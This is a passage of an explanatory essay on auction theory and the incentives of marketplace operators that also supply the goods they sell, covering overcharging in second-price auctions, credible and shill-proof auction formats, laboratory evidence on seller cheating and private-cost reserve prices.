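# Conflicts of interest when a marketplace operator also supplies what it sells

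## What goes wrong when the auctioneer also owns what is sold?

A marketplace operator runs a market. It collects the bids, decides who gets what and sets what each buyer pays. A supplier owns or controls the goods. At a farm auction these are usually different people. The farmer owns the tractor, and the auctioneer takes bids on it for a commission. In much of online commerce, one company operates the market and also supplies some or all of what is sold there. That company sees every bid and profits directly from the price it sets. Economists treat this as a problem of incentives, asking whether the company gains by breaking its own rules and whether anyone would notice.

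### Who holds which role

When someone searches on Google, advertisers bid to buy the ad slots around the results. Google owns the page and runs the auction, so it is both the supplier and the marketplace operator. It also sets the minimum quality thresholds an ad must meet to appear in a given position, according to a Google help page for advertisers.

Cloud companies rent out computers by the hour, and some of their machines are always idle. Amazon rents out its idle ones at a discount as "spot instances". ITPro's *Amazon opens EC2 up to auction-style payments* reported that, at launch, customers bid for the unused capacity, and a customer whose bid exceeded the current spot price got the machine. Today Amazon sets the spot price itself and adjusts it gradually based on long-term supply and demand, according to *Spot Instances*, a page of Amazon's cloud documentation. Under both arrangements,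 Amazon owns the machines and runs the market for them.

A retail site with house brands only partly merges the roles of operator and supplier, and it need not hold auctions. Independent merchants supply some of the goods, the site's owner supplies others under its own label, and the owner decides the order in which shoppers see them all.

Many online operators don't supply what they sell. eBay sells other people's goods, and an advertising exchange sells slots on other companies' websites. Chung, Wu and Shi (2025), in *Foundations of Platform-Assisted Auctions*, treat platform, seller and buyer as separate parties because a platform in the middle can cheat both of the others, by telling the buyer that the price was higher than it was and the seller that it was lower. When one company is both platform and seller, it can deceive only the buyer, and nobody on the selling side has a reason to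 check the accounts. Lovén, Gujar and colleagues (2026), in *Credibility Trilemma in Polymatroidal Service Markets*, use a similar split for markets in computing services, with an operator, an "integrator" that bundles capacity and offers it, and a user's software agent as the buyer. They judge the problem most acute when the operator and the integrator are the same legal entity, as in their example of a smart building where the firm that provides the local computing also auctions it.

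### How the auctions work

In a survey of auction theory, Klemperer (1999) lists four basic types of auction. Three are relevant here, and the same example can illustrate all three. A single item is for sale, and two bidders value it at 10 and 6.

In an ascending auction, the kind used in art sales, the price rises until only one bidder remains. If several identical units are for sale, it rises until there are as many bidders as units. If two bidders want a single unit, and one would pay up to 10 and the other up to 6, the weaker bidder drops out at 6 and the stronger one wins at about that price. No one else, including the auctioneer, learns that the winner would have paid up to 10.

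In a first-price auction, each bidder submits one sealed bid, and the winner pays what it bid. A sensible bidder bids less than its full value, because paying full value would bring no gain. How much less depends on its guess about the rival. Suppose each bidder knows only that the other's value is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 20. If both reason the same way, each does best by bidding half its own value. Bidders with values of 10 and 6 therefore bid 5 and 3, and the winner pays 5.

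A second-price auction also takes sealed bids, but the winner pays the highest losing bid. A bidder's own bid then determines only whether it wins, because someone else's bid sets the price. If a bidder who values the item at 10 bids only 8, it still beats a rival at 6 and still pays 6, but against a rival at 9 it loses an item it could have bought at a gain of 1. If it bids 12 instead, it beats a rival at 11 but pays 11, a loss of 1, and against any rival below 10 the higher bid makes no difference. Bidding one's true value is therefore best whatever the others do, and economists call auction rules with this property strategyproof.

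The economist William Vickrey set out this reasoning in 1961, and the format often carries his name, but stamp dealers were using it decades earlier. *Vickrey Auctions in Practice* (Lucking-Reiley, 2000) traces it back to an 1893 sale by post in Massachusetts. The paper also reprints the terms of an 1897 sale by the New York dealer William P. Brown, which included an example for customers. If a lot drew offers of $1.60, $2 and $10, the $10 bidder would get it for $2.10, one small step above the next-best offer.

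*The quest for the perfect auction* (Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences, 2020) summarizes Vickrey's result that the best-known auction formats bring in the same expected revenue if bidders are rational and risk neutral and each has a purely private value for the item. In the example with values between 0 and 20, the first-price and second-price auctions both yield 6.67 on average, so the seller loses nothing on average by charging the winner only the second-highest bid.

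Sellers usually set a reserve price, below which they will not sell. If the bids are 10 and 6 and the reserve is 7, the winner of a second-price auction pays 7. The seller may announce the reserve or keep it secret. Google's thresholds for search ads serve as reserve prices. An advertiser with no eligible rival pays the reserve price, according to Google's *Ad Rank thresholds*.

### The promise that textbook theory takes for granted

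All of this assumes that the auctioneer binds himself to his procedures and that the bidders know it. *Credible Mechanisms* (Akbarpour and Li, 2018) quotes the assumption from a 1987 survey by the economists Preston McAfee and John McMillan, in which the auctioneer "cannot change his procedures after observing the bids", even if he would like to. Auction theory mostly studies the bidders' temptations rather than the auctioneer's.

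Skreta (2013) calls a related part of this assumption far-fetched, namely that a seller whose item fails to reach the reserve will keep it off the market for good. Christie's in Chicago has put unsold wine up for auction again, and the US government does the same with timber and oil tracts. Those sellers act openly, but a second-price auction lets the operator break its promise much less visibly.

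In the earlier example with two bidders and no reserve price, suppose the operator opens the envelopes and finds bids of 10 and 6. The winner should pay 6, but the operator tells it that the best rival bid was 9.99 and charges that, keeping 3.99 more than it should. The winner pays because it was willing to pay up to 10. It cannot detect the lie, because an honest auction with a real rival bid of 9.99 would have looked the same to it. The loser learns only that 6 was too little, which is true.

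*Credible Auctions* (Akbarpour and Li, 2020) notes that an overcharge in a second-price auction can have an "innocent explanation". It calls an auction credible if the operator can never profit from a breach that every bidder could explain innocently. A first-price auction prevents this kind of overcharging because the winner knows its own bid and, according to Akbarpour and Li's 2018 slides, would sue and win. Publishing the price after a second-price auction offers only limited protection. If the operator posts 9.99, the losing bidder who offered 6 can suppose that a third bidder came second, unless it knows that there were only two bidders.

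The operator can charge the buyer 9.99 in several ways. It can misstate the second bid. It can enter a phantom bid, an invented offer meant only to raise what a real bidder pays. Or it can raise the reserve price after reading the bids, a practice that Banchio, Skrzypacz and Yang (2025) mention in *Dynamic Threats to Credible Auctions* by its trade name, soft reserve prices.

Some auctioneers do give in to this temptation. Jeff Purser, a former stamp auctioneer in Connecticut, told Lucking-Reiley that his terms of sale in the 1980s promised to reduce every postal bid to one step above the next highest. After one sale, with a bank loan due the next day, his wife discovered that he had charged an elderly and trusting customer the full bid on every lot. She offered to go along with it if the next catalogue said that the rule applied "unless we need the money", and he recalculated the invoices.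 As far as the story goes, the customer had noticed nothing. One man's confession doesn't show how common the practice was, but the motive and opportunity were the same as in the example.

An auctioneer has a stronger temptation to cheat when he owns the item. When Lucking-Reiley wrote, a stamp auctioneer selling on a collector's behalf typically earned about 25 percent of the price, counting fees from both buyer and seller, so he would have kept about 1 of the extra 3.99. When he owned the stamp himself, as he often did, he would have kept all of it. Online auction sites at the time charged 5 percent or less, so they would have kept at most 0.20.

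A small commission offers less protection than these figures suggest, because an operator may take more than its commission. Akbarpour and Li describe a middleman who earns a 10 percent commission and carries a seller's price to a buyer. If neither side sees what the other paid or received, he can quote the buyer a higher price and keep the whole difference, as if he were the supplier.

Bidders who suspect cheating bid less. Herbert Trenchard, a veteran collector whom Lucking-Reiley interviewed, kept his postal bids conservative and sent none to firms he did not trust. In the 0-to-20 example, an operator who charges just under the top bid averages 13.33, twice the honest 6.67, so long as bidders believe the operator and bid their true values. Once all of them expect to pay their own bid, they treat the sale as a first-price auction and halve their bids, which brings the cheating operator's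 average back down to 6.67. An honest operator whom nobody believes does worst, averaging 3.33, because it receives the halved bids and still charges only the second-highest.

In *Two Models of Bid-Taker Cheating in Vickrey Auctions*, Rothkopf and Harstad (1995) find that an honest seller in their one-off model will not choose the second-price format. In their model of repeated sales, a trusted seller who cheats whenever it is profitable eventually destroys that trust. Rothkopf, Teisberg and Kahn (1990), in *Why Are Vickrey Auctions Rare?*, had already suggested fear of cheating as one reason so few sellers use the format. The stamp trade does not fit that explanation well. By Trenchard's estimate, at least several hundred firms had run second-price sales by post before 1961, and from the 1930s on most postal stamp sales used the rule. Perhaps a dealer who depends on returning customers can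 keep enough of their trust, even if the shrewder ones bid less than they would be willing to pay.

### Three conflicts that go by one name

Overcharging stems from the simplest conflict of interest, in which the operator earns more when prices are higher. Any auctioneer on commission has this conflict, and owning the goods strengthens it. The term "conflict of interest" also covers two other situations, in which the harm does not come from a false bill.

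One problem is that the operator controls how much is on offer. Suppose it has two identical machines to rent, three customers who each want one bid 10, 6 and 1, and each winner pays the highest losing bid. If the operator offers both machines, each winner pays 1 and it takes 2. If it keeps one back and claims to have only one, the winner pays 6. Economists call this withholding. The bids are genuine and the price is calculated correctly from them, but the operator has misstated the number of machines, which customers cannot check. Lovén and colleagues therefore treat understated capacity as a separate breach from overcharging and phantom bids. Anyone who controls the supply can commit it, whether or not they run the auction.

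Another problem is that the operator competes with the merchants who sell on its market. Suppose a merchant offers a kettle at 40 on a site that takes 15 percent, so the site earns 6 from a sale. The site's own kettle costs it 26 and sells at 36, which earns it 10. The site therefore earns 4 more each time it steers a shopper to its own kettle, by ranking it first or by other means. This is called self-preferencing. The merchant loses a sale. The shopper pays 4 less, and whether they are worse off depends on which kettle was better.

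A company that sells search ads on its own pages has the first two conflicts, since it profits from the price and decides how many slots there are. A cloud company with spare machines has the same two conflicts. The retail site profits from the price through its commission and also competes with the merchants. A remedy for one conflict may not fix another. For example, a perfect check of bills against bids would reveal the 9.99, but it would not show that the operator had kept a machine back.

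### A high price and a dishonest one

If the operator in the first example announces before anyone bids that it will not sell below 9.99, the bidder who values the item at 10 still wins and pays 9.99. The outcome is the same, but the operator has done nothing dishonest. If the buyer has nowhere else to go, the operator is using market power, the ability to hold a price above the level that competition would allow. That may well be a fair ground for complaint, but not for a complaint of dishonesty.

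An operator that announces a reserve price before bidding risks leaving the item unsold, a risk it could avoid by cheating and setting the price after reading the bids. If two bidders' values are each equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 20, and an unsold item is worth nothing to the seller, the best reserve to announce is 10. This raises average revenue from 6.67 to 8.33, but one auction in four ends without a sale because both bidders value the item below 10. An operator that reads the bids before setting the price averages 13.33 and always sells, as long as bidders keep believing that it follows the rules.

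Comparing the price with costs or with what a competitor would charge can show market power, but showing dishonesty requires comparing it with the bids and with what the operator announced. An excessive price can be consistent with the bids, and a modest one can be inconsistent with them, as when the operator charges 6.50 but the auction rule sets the price at 6.

Since honesty depends on what the operator announced, the same act can be a breach in one place and legal and customary in another. Akbarpour and Li cite a 2000 *New York Times* report that local regulations allowed the city's auction houses to call out fake bids up to an item's secret reserve price. A bidder who pays a secret reserve price cannot tell whether the operator set it before the bidding or after reading the bids. Nor can the bidder judge whether the price is reasonable, because an owner's cost is often private. Banchio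 and colleagues give the examples of a homeowner's attachment to the house and an online seller's chance of a sale elsewhere. Amazon now sets its spot price itself, so there is no second bid to misreport, and the only announced rule left to test is that the price follows long-term supply and demand.

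## Which auction rules leave the operator no reason to cheat?

Vickrey himself saw that the second-price auction invites this kind of cheating. In 1961 he called the first-price auction "automatically self-policing" and thought that a second-price auction would need special arrangements to restrain the auctioneer. Akbarpour and Li generalized his remark by asking which rules an operator would follow even if it could break them whenever no bidder would notice.

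### An operator on the telephone

In Akbarpour and Li's model, the operator announces its rules and then contacts bidders privately, one at a time. It sends a bidder a message such as "the price is now 8, are you in or out?", gets a reply and contacts the next, until it names a winner and a price. When the sale is over, each bidder knows only its own exchanges with the operator, whether it won and what it paid.

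Auction rules are credible if no undetectable deviation from them raises the operator's expected revenue. A deviation is undetectable if, for each bidder, there is some possible set of rivals' values under which an honest operator would have produced exactly what that bidder saw. Those values may be unlikely, and the set that fits what one bidder saw may contradict the set that fits what another saw. Bidders know whether they received the item, so the operator cannot sell counterfeit copies to several winners.

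If all bidders called out their bids in public, the operator would have nothing to misreport. But bidders often want privacy. A mobile phone company may not want its rivals to learn what a band of spectrum is worth to it, and the auctioneers in recent Irish, Dutch, Austrian and Swiss spectrum sales kept the losing bids secret even after the sales ended. Sellers like privacy too, because it makes collusion among bidders harder.

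The main result concerns a single item. Each bidder has a private value for it, independent of the others' values, and the operator has no reason to expect one bidder to value it more than another. Only the winner pays. The operator wants revenue and has no use for an unsold item. The result also requires v − (1 − F(v))/f(v) to rise with v, where F(v) is the probability that a bidder's value is below v and f(v) is the density at v. This expression, called the virtual value, measures the extra revenue from selling to a bidder with value v. When values are equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 20, as in the earlier examples, it equals 2v − 20. The best reserve price is 10 because the virtual value becomes positive there.

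Akbarpour and Li look only at revenue-optimal auctions, which earn the highest expected revenue given what the operator knows about bidders' values. They prove that no such auction can be static (each bidder sends a single message), strategyproof and credible all at once. Any two of the three are possible. The table also includes the Dutch auction, in which the price starts high and falls until someone accepts it. Every format in the table uses the optimal reserve price.

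| Format | Static | Strategyproof | Credible |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-price | Yes | No | Yes |
| Second-price | Yes | Yes | No |
| Ascending | No | Yes | Yes |
| Dutch | No | No | Yes |

### Why sealed bids lead to first-price auctions

In a static auction, the operator has every bid before it decides anything. Suppose that, under the rules, a winner who bid 10 might owe 6 or 8, depending on the other bids. The winner cannot see those bids and has to accept either price as honest, so the operator can charge 8 when the rules call for 6. The operator can cheat in the same way under any rule that makes the winner's payment depend on someone else's bid. In a credible static auction, each sealed message must therefore commit its sender to a single price if it wins, and that price is in effect the bid. With symmetric bidders, a revenue-optimal auction sells to whoever values the item most, which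 here means the highest bidder, so a revenue-optimal auction that is both static and credible is a first-price auction.

Conversely, a first-price auction gives the operator no reason to cheat. The winner would notice being charged more than their bid, so the most the operator can collect is the highest bid, which it already receives under the rules.

The format is not strategyproof, though, since bidders have to guess how far below their value to bid.

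The trilemma covers only revenue-optimal auctions, so a fixed price can avoid it. Suppose the operator asks both bidders in the 0-to-20 example, at the same time, whether they would pay 11.55, and sells to the first bidder on a published list who says yes. This procedure has all three properties: it is static, an honest answer is always best for the bidders, and the operator has nothing to gain by lying. But it earns 7.70 on average, compared with 8.33 for the best auction, because it sometimes sells to the bidder who values the item less and turns away bidders who value it between 10 and 11.55. With five bidders, the best fixed price earns about 13 percent less than the best auction.

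### Why a rising price keeps the operator honest

An ascending auction is credible because the operator does not know how high the last bidder will go. Suppose two bidders value the item at 16 and 12, and the price starts at the reserve of 10. The weaker bidder quits at 12, and an honest operator would sell to the other bidder for 12. The operator could instead ring that bidder and pretend that the rival is still in at 14, and the bidder could not detect the lie. But the operator knows only that this bidder's value is between 12 and 20, so there is a one in four chance that the bidder quits before 14 and the item goes unsold. The operator cannot then go back to the bidder who quit at 12, because that bidder knows it is out. On average the lie brings in 10.50, less than the 12 already on offer.

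The same holds for any fake price q above 12. It brings in q(20 − q)/8 on average, which falls as q rises. But if there is no reserve price and the weaker bidder quits below 10, the lie can raise the operator's average revenue. For example, if that bidder quits at 6, an operator that pushes the price to 10 succeeds with probability 10/14 and averages 7.14 instead of 6. The ascending auction is therefore credible only if the operator openly sets the best reserve price at the start.

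Akbarpour and Li's general proof avoids such case-by-case calculations. In an ascending auction, bidders do best by staying in until the price reaches their value, whatever undetectable lies the operator tells. If some lie were profitable, the operator could therefore announce it as the official rule, and bidders would act just as before. The new rules would then earn more than a revenue-optimal auction, which is impossible.

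"Credible Auctions: A Trilemma" shows that, apart from some technical cases, the ascending auction is the only revenue-optimal strategyproof format that is credible. In any other such format, a bidder who might still win must at some point reveal more than the minimum they would pay before their price is settled, and the operator can use that information to charge them more. Sometimes the operator has to start lying midway through the auction, because an inflated bill at the end would contradict what the bidders had already been told.

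This protection disappears if bidders tell the operator their limits in advance. Many people who cannot attend an auction leave a maximum bid with the auctioneer, who bids for them. *When does cheating on mail-in bids pay?* finds that in an ascending auction with no reserve and one such bid, cheating raises the auctioneer's revenue when the absent bidder is more likely to have the highest value than the second highest. Porter and Shoham (2004) make a similar point about eBay's automatic bidding in *On Cheating in Sealed-Bid Auctions*. If everyone leaves a maximum with the site, the sale is essentially a second-price auction despite the rising price.

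### Rules that resist phantom bids

A narrower way to cheat is to bid in one's own sale. eBay forbids this, but *Shill-Proof Auctions* (Komo, Kominers and Roughgarden, 2024) cites a study estimating that nearly 10 percent of bidders on eBay's car site were shills. In the paper's model, the operator cannot lie about what real bidders do and can cheat only by adding fake bidders, whom nobody can tell from real ones.

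Auctions can resist phantom bids at two levels. An auction is weakly shill-proof if phantom bids do not pay on average, given what the operator learns as the sale proceeds. The ascending auction with the best reserve is weakly shill-proof, for the same reason that the fake bid of 14 failed. An auction is strongly shill-proof if phantom bids would not pay even for an operator that knew every bidder's value. The ascending auction is not strongly shill-proof, because an operator that knew the values were 16 and 12 would run the price up to just under 16.

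The Dutch auction passes both tests because the first bid ends it. A phantom bidder would win the item, leaving the operator with no revenue. Komo and colleagues prove that, among revenue-optimal auctions in which everyone sees every bid, only the Dutch auction with the best reserve is strongly shill-proof. In any other such auction, a bidder can at some point show interest without ending the sale. A phantom bidder can do this to raise the effective reserve or to make competition look stronger, so that real bidders offer more.

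The difference between the two tests matters when an operator has long records of what its customers have paid, because it may be able to predict a bidder's value well enough to place a phantom bid safely. The Dutch auction removes the operator's reason to do this, but bidders again have to guess how far below their value to let the price fall before bidding.

Komo and colleagues also show that any revenue-optimal auction that is strongly shill-proof is credible, and any that is credible is weakly shill-proof. Neither implication holds in reverse. For example, under some distributions of values, an operator can run an ascending auction up to a certain price and then take sealed second-price bids from the remaining bidders, without being able to profit from phantom bids. A phantom bidder would have to stay in as the price rises to reach the sealed stage, and would risk winning. But the operator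 can still misstate the second-highest bid afterwards, so the auction is weakly shill-proof but not credible.

### What people did when they could cheat

Dianat and Freer (2023), in *Credibility in second-price auctions*, tested the theory with 285 people in a laboratory at the University of East Anglia. Each auction had two buyers and one seller. The computer gave each buyer a private value between 0 and 100 tokens, with every number equally likely, and the seller kept the revenue. Everyone played ten rounds, and the computer anonymously reshuffled the groups each round so that no seller could build a reputation.

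Some groups played a first-price auction and others an honest second-price auction, with the computer setting the price in both. In a third version, the instructions stated the second-price rule but also told everyone that the seller could choose the winner and charge any price up to the winner's bid. Theory predicts that sellers in this version will always charge the full bid and that buyers, expecting this, will bid half their value, as in a first-price auction.

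Of the 48 sellers who could cheat, 45 overcharged at least once. The 23 who overcharged in every round took an average of 91 percent of the gap between the two bids, and only six of them always took all of it. Another 22 overcharged in some rounds and took 36 percent of the gap over the whole session. The average across all 48 was 60 percent. Sellers were more likely to cheat when the gap was larger, by about four percentage points for every extra ten tokens. Most of the 48 were not habitual liars. In a separate task, where a false report would have earned them more money and gone unpunished, 43 told the truth, according to Dianat and Freer's preprint.

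Buyers bid less when sellers could cheat, though not as little as the theory predicts. On average they bid 83 percent of what the item was worth to them, compared with 101 percent in the honest second-price auction and 74 percent in the first-price auction. They seem to have expected a price between the two bids, and most sellers did charge one.

To find out why sellers held back, Dianat and Freer reran the third version with 72 new participants and no mention of a second-price rule. Sellers had the same options as before, but they took 27 percentage points more of the gap, and buyers cut their bids to 75 percent of value, about the first-price level. Sellers had held back earlier because the rule was stated, even though nobody enforced it. This is good evidence about individuals who type in a price while the person they overcharge sits in the same experiment. It may be weak evidence about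 a company whose staff set a pricing formula once and apply it to millions of sales.

### Who pays for distrust

An honest operator loses revenue if bidders suspect it might cheat, because they bid less. Porter and Shoham suppose that bidders in a second-price auction know the probability P that the seller will cheat, and that a cheating seller charges the winner its full bid. If N bidders have values equally likely to fall anywhere in a range that starts at zero, each bids (N − 1)/(N − 1 + P) of its value. With two bidders and a 50 percent chance of cheating, each bids two-thirds of its value, and an honest seller loses a third of its revenue. The loss drops to 11 percent with five bidders and half a percent with 100, because the top two bids tend to be closer together when there are more bidders.

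In the 0-to-20 example with no reserve price, an honest seller under this suspicion averages 4.44 and a cheating one 8.89. Half the sellers are honest, so the average across all sellers is 6.67, the same as if all of them were honest and trusted. Buyers as a group lose nothing if they have judged the risk correctly, and the cheating sellers' extra revenue in effect comes from the honest ones. The buyers who lose are those who trust sellers more than they should, like the elderly stamp collector in Connecticut.

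By the same arithmetic, an operator that everyone knows will cheat does no worse in the 0-to-20 example than an honest operator that everyone trusts. This weakens the common argument that an operator must earn less if it can't commit to being honest. In Dianat and Freer's laboratory, sellers who could cheat did much better than honest ones, taking in 53 tokens a sale, against 36 in the honest second-price auction and 50 in the first-price auction. Buyers lowered their bids too little to protect themselves. They also had no way to leave, and outside a laboratory some might have.

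Distrust can cost the operator more when bidders find another way to protect themselves. *Auctions without commitment in the auto-bidding world* (Mehta and Perlroth, 2023, both at Google) analyses one such defence, for advertisers who buy many ad slots at once through automated bidding. An advertiser can either state the most it will pay for any one customer, or cap its average cost and let the software buy as much as the cap allows.

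Suppose each slot brings one customer, and the slots' minimum prices are spread evenly, with ten slots for each unit of price. An advertiser that will pay up to 10 for any slot buys 100 of them at an average of 5, for a total of 500. An operator that sees this bid can raise the minimum on each of those slots to 10 and collect 1,000. If the advertiser instead caps its average cost at 5, it still gets 100 slots for 500, but raising the minimums now reduces the operator's revenue. If the operator raises every minimum below 4 to 4, the advertiser can buy only 80 slots within its cap, and the operator collects 400. In Mehta and Perlroth's model with one advertiser, the operator therefore announces a reserve price of zero and keeps to it.

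Mehta and Perlroth show that an advertiser does better with the average cap if it doubts the operator's honesty, even when it only wants to maximize profit. If the operator is in fact honest, this doubt can reduce its revenue, and in one case they construct, the loss is arbitrarily large.

Other operators have responded to distrust by changing their rules. *Credible, Truthful, and Two-Round (Optimal) Auctions via Cryptographic Commitments* (Ferreira and Weinberg, 2020) reports that major advertising exchanges moved from second-price to first-price auctions out of a desire for transparency. An exchange has milliseconds to complete a sale, so an ascending auction with many rounds is hardly practical. To be both credible and fast, it has to give up truthful bidding. The paper proposes cryptography as a different solution.

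### Can reputation police what nobody sees?

A company with millions of repeat customers has a reason not to risk losing them by overcharging a few. Akbarpour and Li accept that reputation may help, but say its effect depends on how much the operator values future business and how often its breaches come to light. The second condition is harder to meet, because no single bidder can catch an undetectable deviation in a single sale. In Rothkopf and Harstad's model of repeated sales, as Porter and Shoham describe it, bidders stop trusting the seller only when they catch it cheating.

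Over many sales, a bidder may be able to detect cheating from the pattern of prices. Suppose a bidder in the 0-to-20 example often bids 10 against one honest rival. When it wins, the price should be equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 10. If the operator always charged 9.99, the bidder would notice within days. A more careful operator might charge halfway between the two bids, which would raise the average price from 5 to 7.50. The average alone would not reveal this, because three honest rivals would produce the same average and online bidders often do not know how many rivals they have. But with three honest rivals, the price would be below 5 in one of every eight sales the bidder won, while the halfway price would never be below 5. A bidder with hundreds of comparable sales could notice the difference, provided that demand had not shifted in the meantime. Research on how bidders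 learn from repeated auctions has mostly assumed that the seller follows its announced rules, according to *Learning against Non-credible Auctions* (2023).

Bidders could also detect the false bid of 9.99 by pooling their records after the sale. Akbarpour and Li show that the pool must include every bidder, because the operator can attribute the false bid to anyone who stays out. Competing firms have good reasons not to show each other their bids.

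Mehta and Perlroth think that repeated dealings, clear reporting and outside audits ease the problem in practice, because advertisers can run experiments and check the results. They also acknowledge that an operator might change its rules too slightly for anyone to notice, and that some advertisers cannot afford to check. One-time sales, such as the privatisation of a state company, have no series of prices to study.

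Even when bidders catch a cheat, their distrust may not be much of a punishment. In the simple 0-to-20 auction, cheating doubles a trusted operator's revenue. Once caught, the operator earns what it would have earned by being honest, and it keeps the extra profit from the years before. Reputation would deter this operator only if bidders took their business elsewhere or sued. Leaving is easiest when rival sellers offer similar goods and hardest when the operator is also the only supplier, as Google is for the ad slots on its own search pages.

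Honest operators earn less trust than they should, because a long run of honest bills can look much like a long run of slightly padded ones. Stamp dealers held second-price auctions by post for decades, but this is weaker evidence that reputation keeps operators honest than it first appears. It shows that customers kept bidding, which they might also have done if many dealers had been padding their bills slightly.

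## What can an operator do when it also controls the supply?

Akbarpour and Li assume that bidders know what is for sale and can work out the best reserve price for themselves. An operator that owns the goods often knows better than the bidders how much it has and what it gives up by selling. Knowing this cost better than they do is enough to give it a reason to cheat, even in a first-price auction.

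### A cost that only the seller knows

A seller's best reserve price rises with its cost. In the 0-to-20 example, the best reserve is the price at which the virtual value equals the cost, or 10 plus half the cost. That is 10 for a seller with no cost and 14 for a seller with a cost of 8. Bidders who don't know the cost can't tell whether a seller that sets a reserve of 14 really has a cost of 8.

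In an example from Banchio and colleagues, two bidders each value an item at 1 or 2, with equal probability, and the seller's cost is either 0 or 0.7. A seller with the higher cost does best with a reserve price of 2. It then sells three times in four and makes an average profit of 0.975, compared with 0.8 if it set the reserve at 1. A seller with no cost sets the reserve at 1 and accepts bids of 1 or 5/3, and a bidder who values the item at 2 then bids 5/3.

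Suppose the seller has no cost and contacts the bidders one at a time. It tells the first bidder that the reserve is 1, and gets a bid of 5/3. If it follows the rules, it will now earn 5/3 whatever the second bidder does. But it can earn more on average by falsely telling the second bidder that its cost is high and the reserve is 2. Half the time, the second bidder values the item at 2 and pays that. Otherwise, the second bidder declines and the seller accepts the first bidder's 5/3. The lie earns an average of 11/6, or about 1.83, compared with about 1.67 for following the rules.

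Neither bidder can detect the lie. The second hears exactly what an honest seller with a high cost would say. The first either wins and pays its own bid, or loses and assumes that its rival also bid 5/3 and won the tie. In Akbarpour and Li's model, this lie would fail because the second bidder would know that the reserve should be 1.

In this small example, the seller could avoid the problem by always setting a reserve of 2, whatever its cost. It would then have nothing to lie about, and it would lose nothing when its cost is zero, because it averages 1.5 with a reserve of either 1 or 2. Banchio and colleagues point out that this works only because there are so few possible values. When values and costs can fall anywhere in a range, the best reserve price depends on the seller's cost, so no single reserve is best for every cost.

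The same lie works in the 0-to-20 example if the seller has no cost but bidders think it might have one. A first bidder who values the item at 16 and hears that the reserve is 10 will bid 11.13. The seller then earns 11.26 on average if it quotes the second bidder a reserve of 10, and 11.46 if it quotes 11.13. The higher quote carries no risk because a second bidder who values the item at less than 11.13 could not have beaten the first bid, and one who values it at more will bid higher than it would have with a reserve of 10.

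If the early bidders all decline, the seller can gain by lying in the other direction and slightly cutting its reserve. This makes a sale more likely, and the price stays up because the last bidder does not know it is the last and bids as if it still had rivals. A seller with a private cost therefore almost always has a profitable lie in the revenue-optimal first-price auction, whether or not an earlier bidder met the reserve.

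In the small example with values of 1 and 2, the first bidder offers less than 5/3 if it expects the seller to use its bid as a reserve price for another bidder. The seller then earns less than it would if it could commit to the rules.

### What the loss of trust costs the seller

Banchio and colleagues prove that no static auction can be both credible and revenue-optimal when the seller's cost is private. They also show that in every credible static auction that treats bidders alike and charges only the winner, the winner pays its own bid and the seller must accept the same range of bids whatever its cost. The cost can matter only at the end, when the seller may keep the item if no bid exceeds it. That option is a secret reserve price, so the result offers one explanation of why sellers use secret reserves so often.

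Staying credible can cost the seller little profit. One of the paper's examples, scaled up to values between 0 and 20, has two bidders and a seller whose cost is equally likely to be 0 or 10. If bidders trusted the seller to match the reserve to its cost, it would set a reserve of 10 or 15, depending on its cost, and average 5.31 after costs. With a single public reserve of 12.5, it averages 4.92. It can earn 5.26, within about 1 percent of what a trusted seller would get, but only with a rule that few bidders would find natural. The seller allows bids of exactly 10, or of 12.5 and above, and turns down the bids of 10 when its cost is 10.

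### Why the ascending auction survives

A sealed bid of 5/3 is the most the first bidder will pay, so the seller can risk asking the second bidder for more and fall back on that bid if the second bidder refuses. In an ascending auction, the seller doesn't know the first bidder's limit. A first bidder who is still in at 12 might go to 13 or to 18. If the seller tells the second bidder that the price is already 15, it may drive away someone who would have stayed until 14 and pushed the first bidder up to that price. The seller does better to ask the second bidder to beat 12 and let the two compete, as the rules already require.

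Akbarpour and Li's general argument for the ascending auction also applies here, because bidders' beliefs about the seller's cost do not change how long they stay in the bidding.

The Dutch auction is credible when everyone knows the seller's cost, but not when only the seller knows it. Suppose the cost is 0.7, the reserve is 2, and every bidder but one has declined. If the seller stays honest, the last bidder pays 2 half the time, for an average profit of 0.65. If the seller instead claims to have no cost and lets the price fall to 1, a last bidder with a value of 1 will pay 1. One with a value of 2 will believe it still has at least two rivals, so it will not risk waiting for a price below 1.8. The average profit is then at least 0.70. In effect, the seller overstates the competition and understates its own cost.

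### What a public reserve price repairs

The seller can tell the second bidder this lie only if it can quote different reserve prices in private. If it publishes one reserve before it talks to anyone, the revenue-optimal first-price auction becomes credible again. A public deadline also works. Some home sellers, for example, accept bids only at a stated hour, such as noon on Sunday. The seller can then quote reserves privately beforehand, because it has no bids yet and gains nothing by changing the reserve it quotes.

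These remedies have limits. A seller may want to keep the sale secret, and losing bidders may not want anyone to know they took part. A public announcement also does not prevent private deals beforehand.

In Banchio and colleagues' example, a seller with no cost offers the first bidder a choice before announcing a reserve. If the bidder bids 1, the seller will announce a reserve of 1 as usual. If it bids 1.48, the seller will announce a reserve of 2 and, if the second bidder doesn't meet it, quietly sell the item to the first bidder for 1.48. A first bidder with a value of 2 gains 0.26 on average from this deal, compared with at most 0.25 under the rules. With such a bidder, the seller averages 1.74 instead of 1.67. Both gains come at the expense of the second bidder, which faces a reserve of 2 instead of the honest reserve of 1.

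*Very Credible Auction* (2026) raises a similar concern about offers made after the bidding. The auctioneer may return with an offer through an alias or a delegate, perhaps long after the bids are in, and the first-price auction fails the paper's stricter standard. Both schemes are easier for an operator that owns the goods, because an auctioneer working for someone else needs the owner's agreement to promise a private sale at 1.48.

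The ascending auction is immune to the kind of deal Banchio and colleagues describe, in which the seller approaches one bidder before the sale. Their model covers only a single sale, so it doesn't show whether a bidder would refuse such a deal for fear of being the victim of the next one.

### Capacity that several buyers share

An operator that owns the supply also knows how its parts are connected. In computing and network services, customers who buy different things often depend on the same server or link. Lovén and colleagues describe such a market by the maximum that each group of buyers can receive in total. Their results apply when an extra buyer raises this maximum by no more for a large group than for a small one, a structure called a polymatroid.

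In the smallest example, either of two buyers could have 2 units alone, but together they can have only 3, so they compete for one unit. Buyer 1 bids 10 per unit and buyer 2 bids 5, so buyer 1 gets 2 units and buyer 2 gets 1. The auction extends the second-price rule to several units by charging each buyer the value that its presence takes away from the others. Without buyer 1, buyer 2 would have had a second unit worth 5 to it, so buyer 1 pays 5 in total. Buyer 2 pays nothing because its presence takes nothing away from buyer 1.

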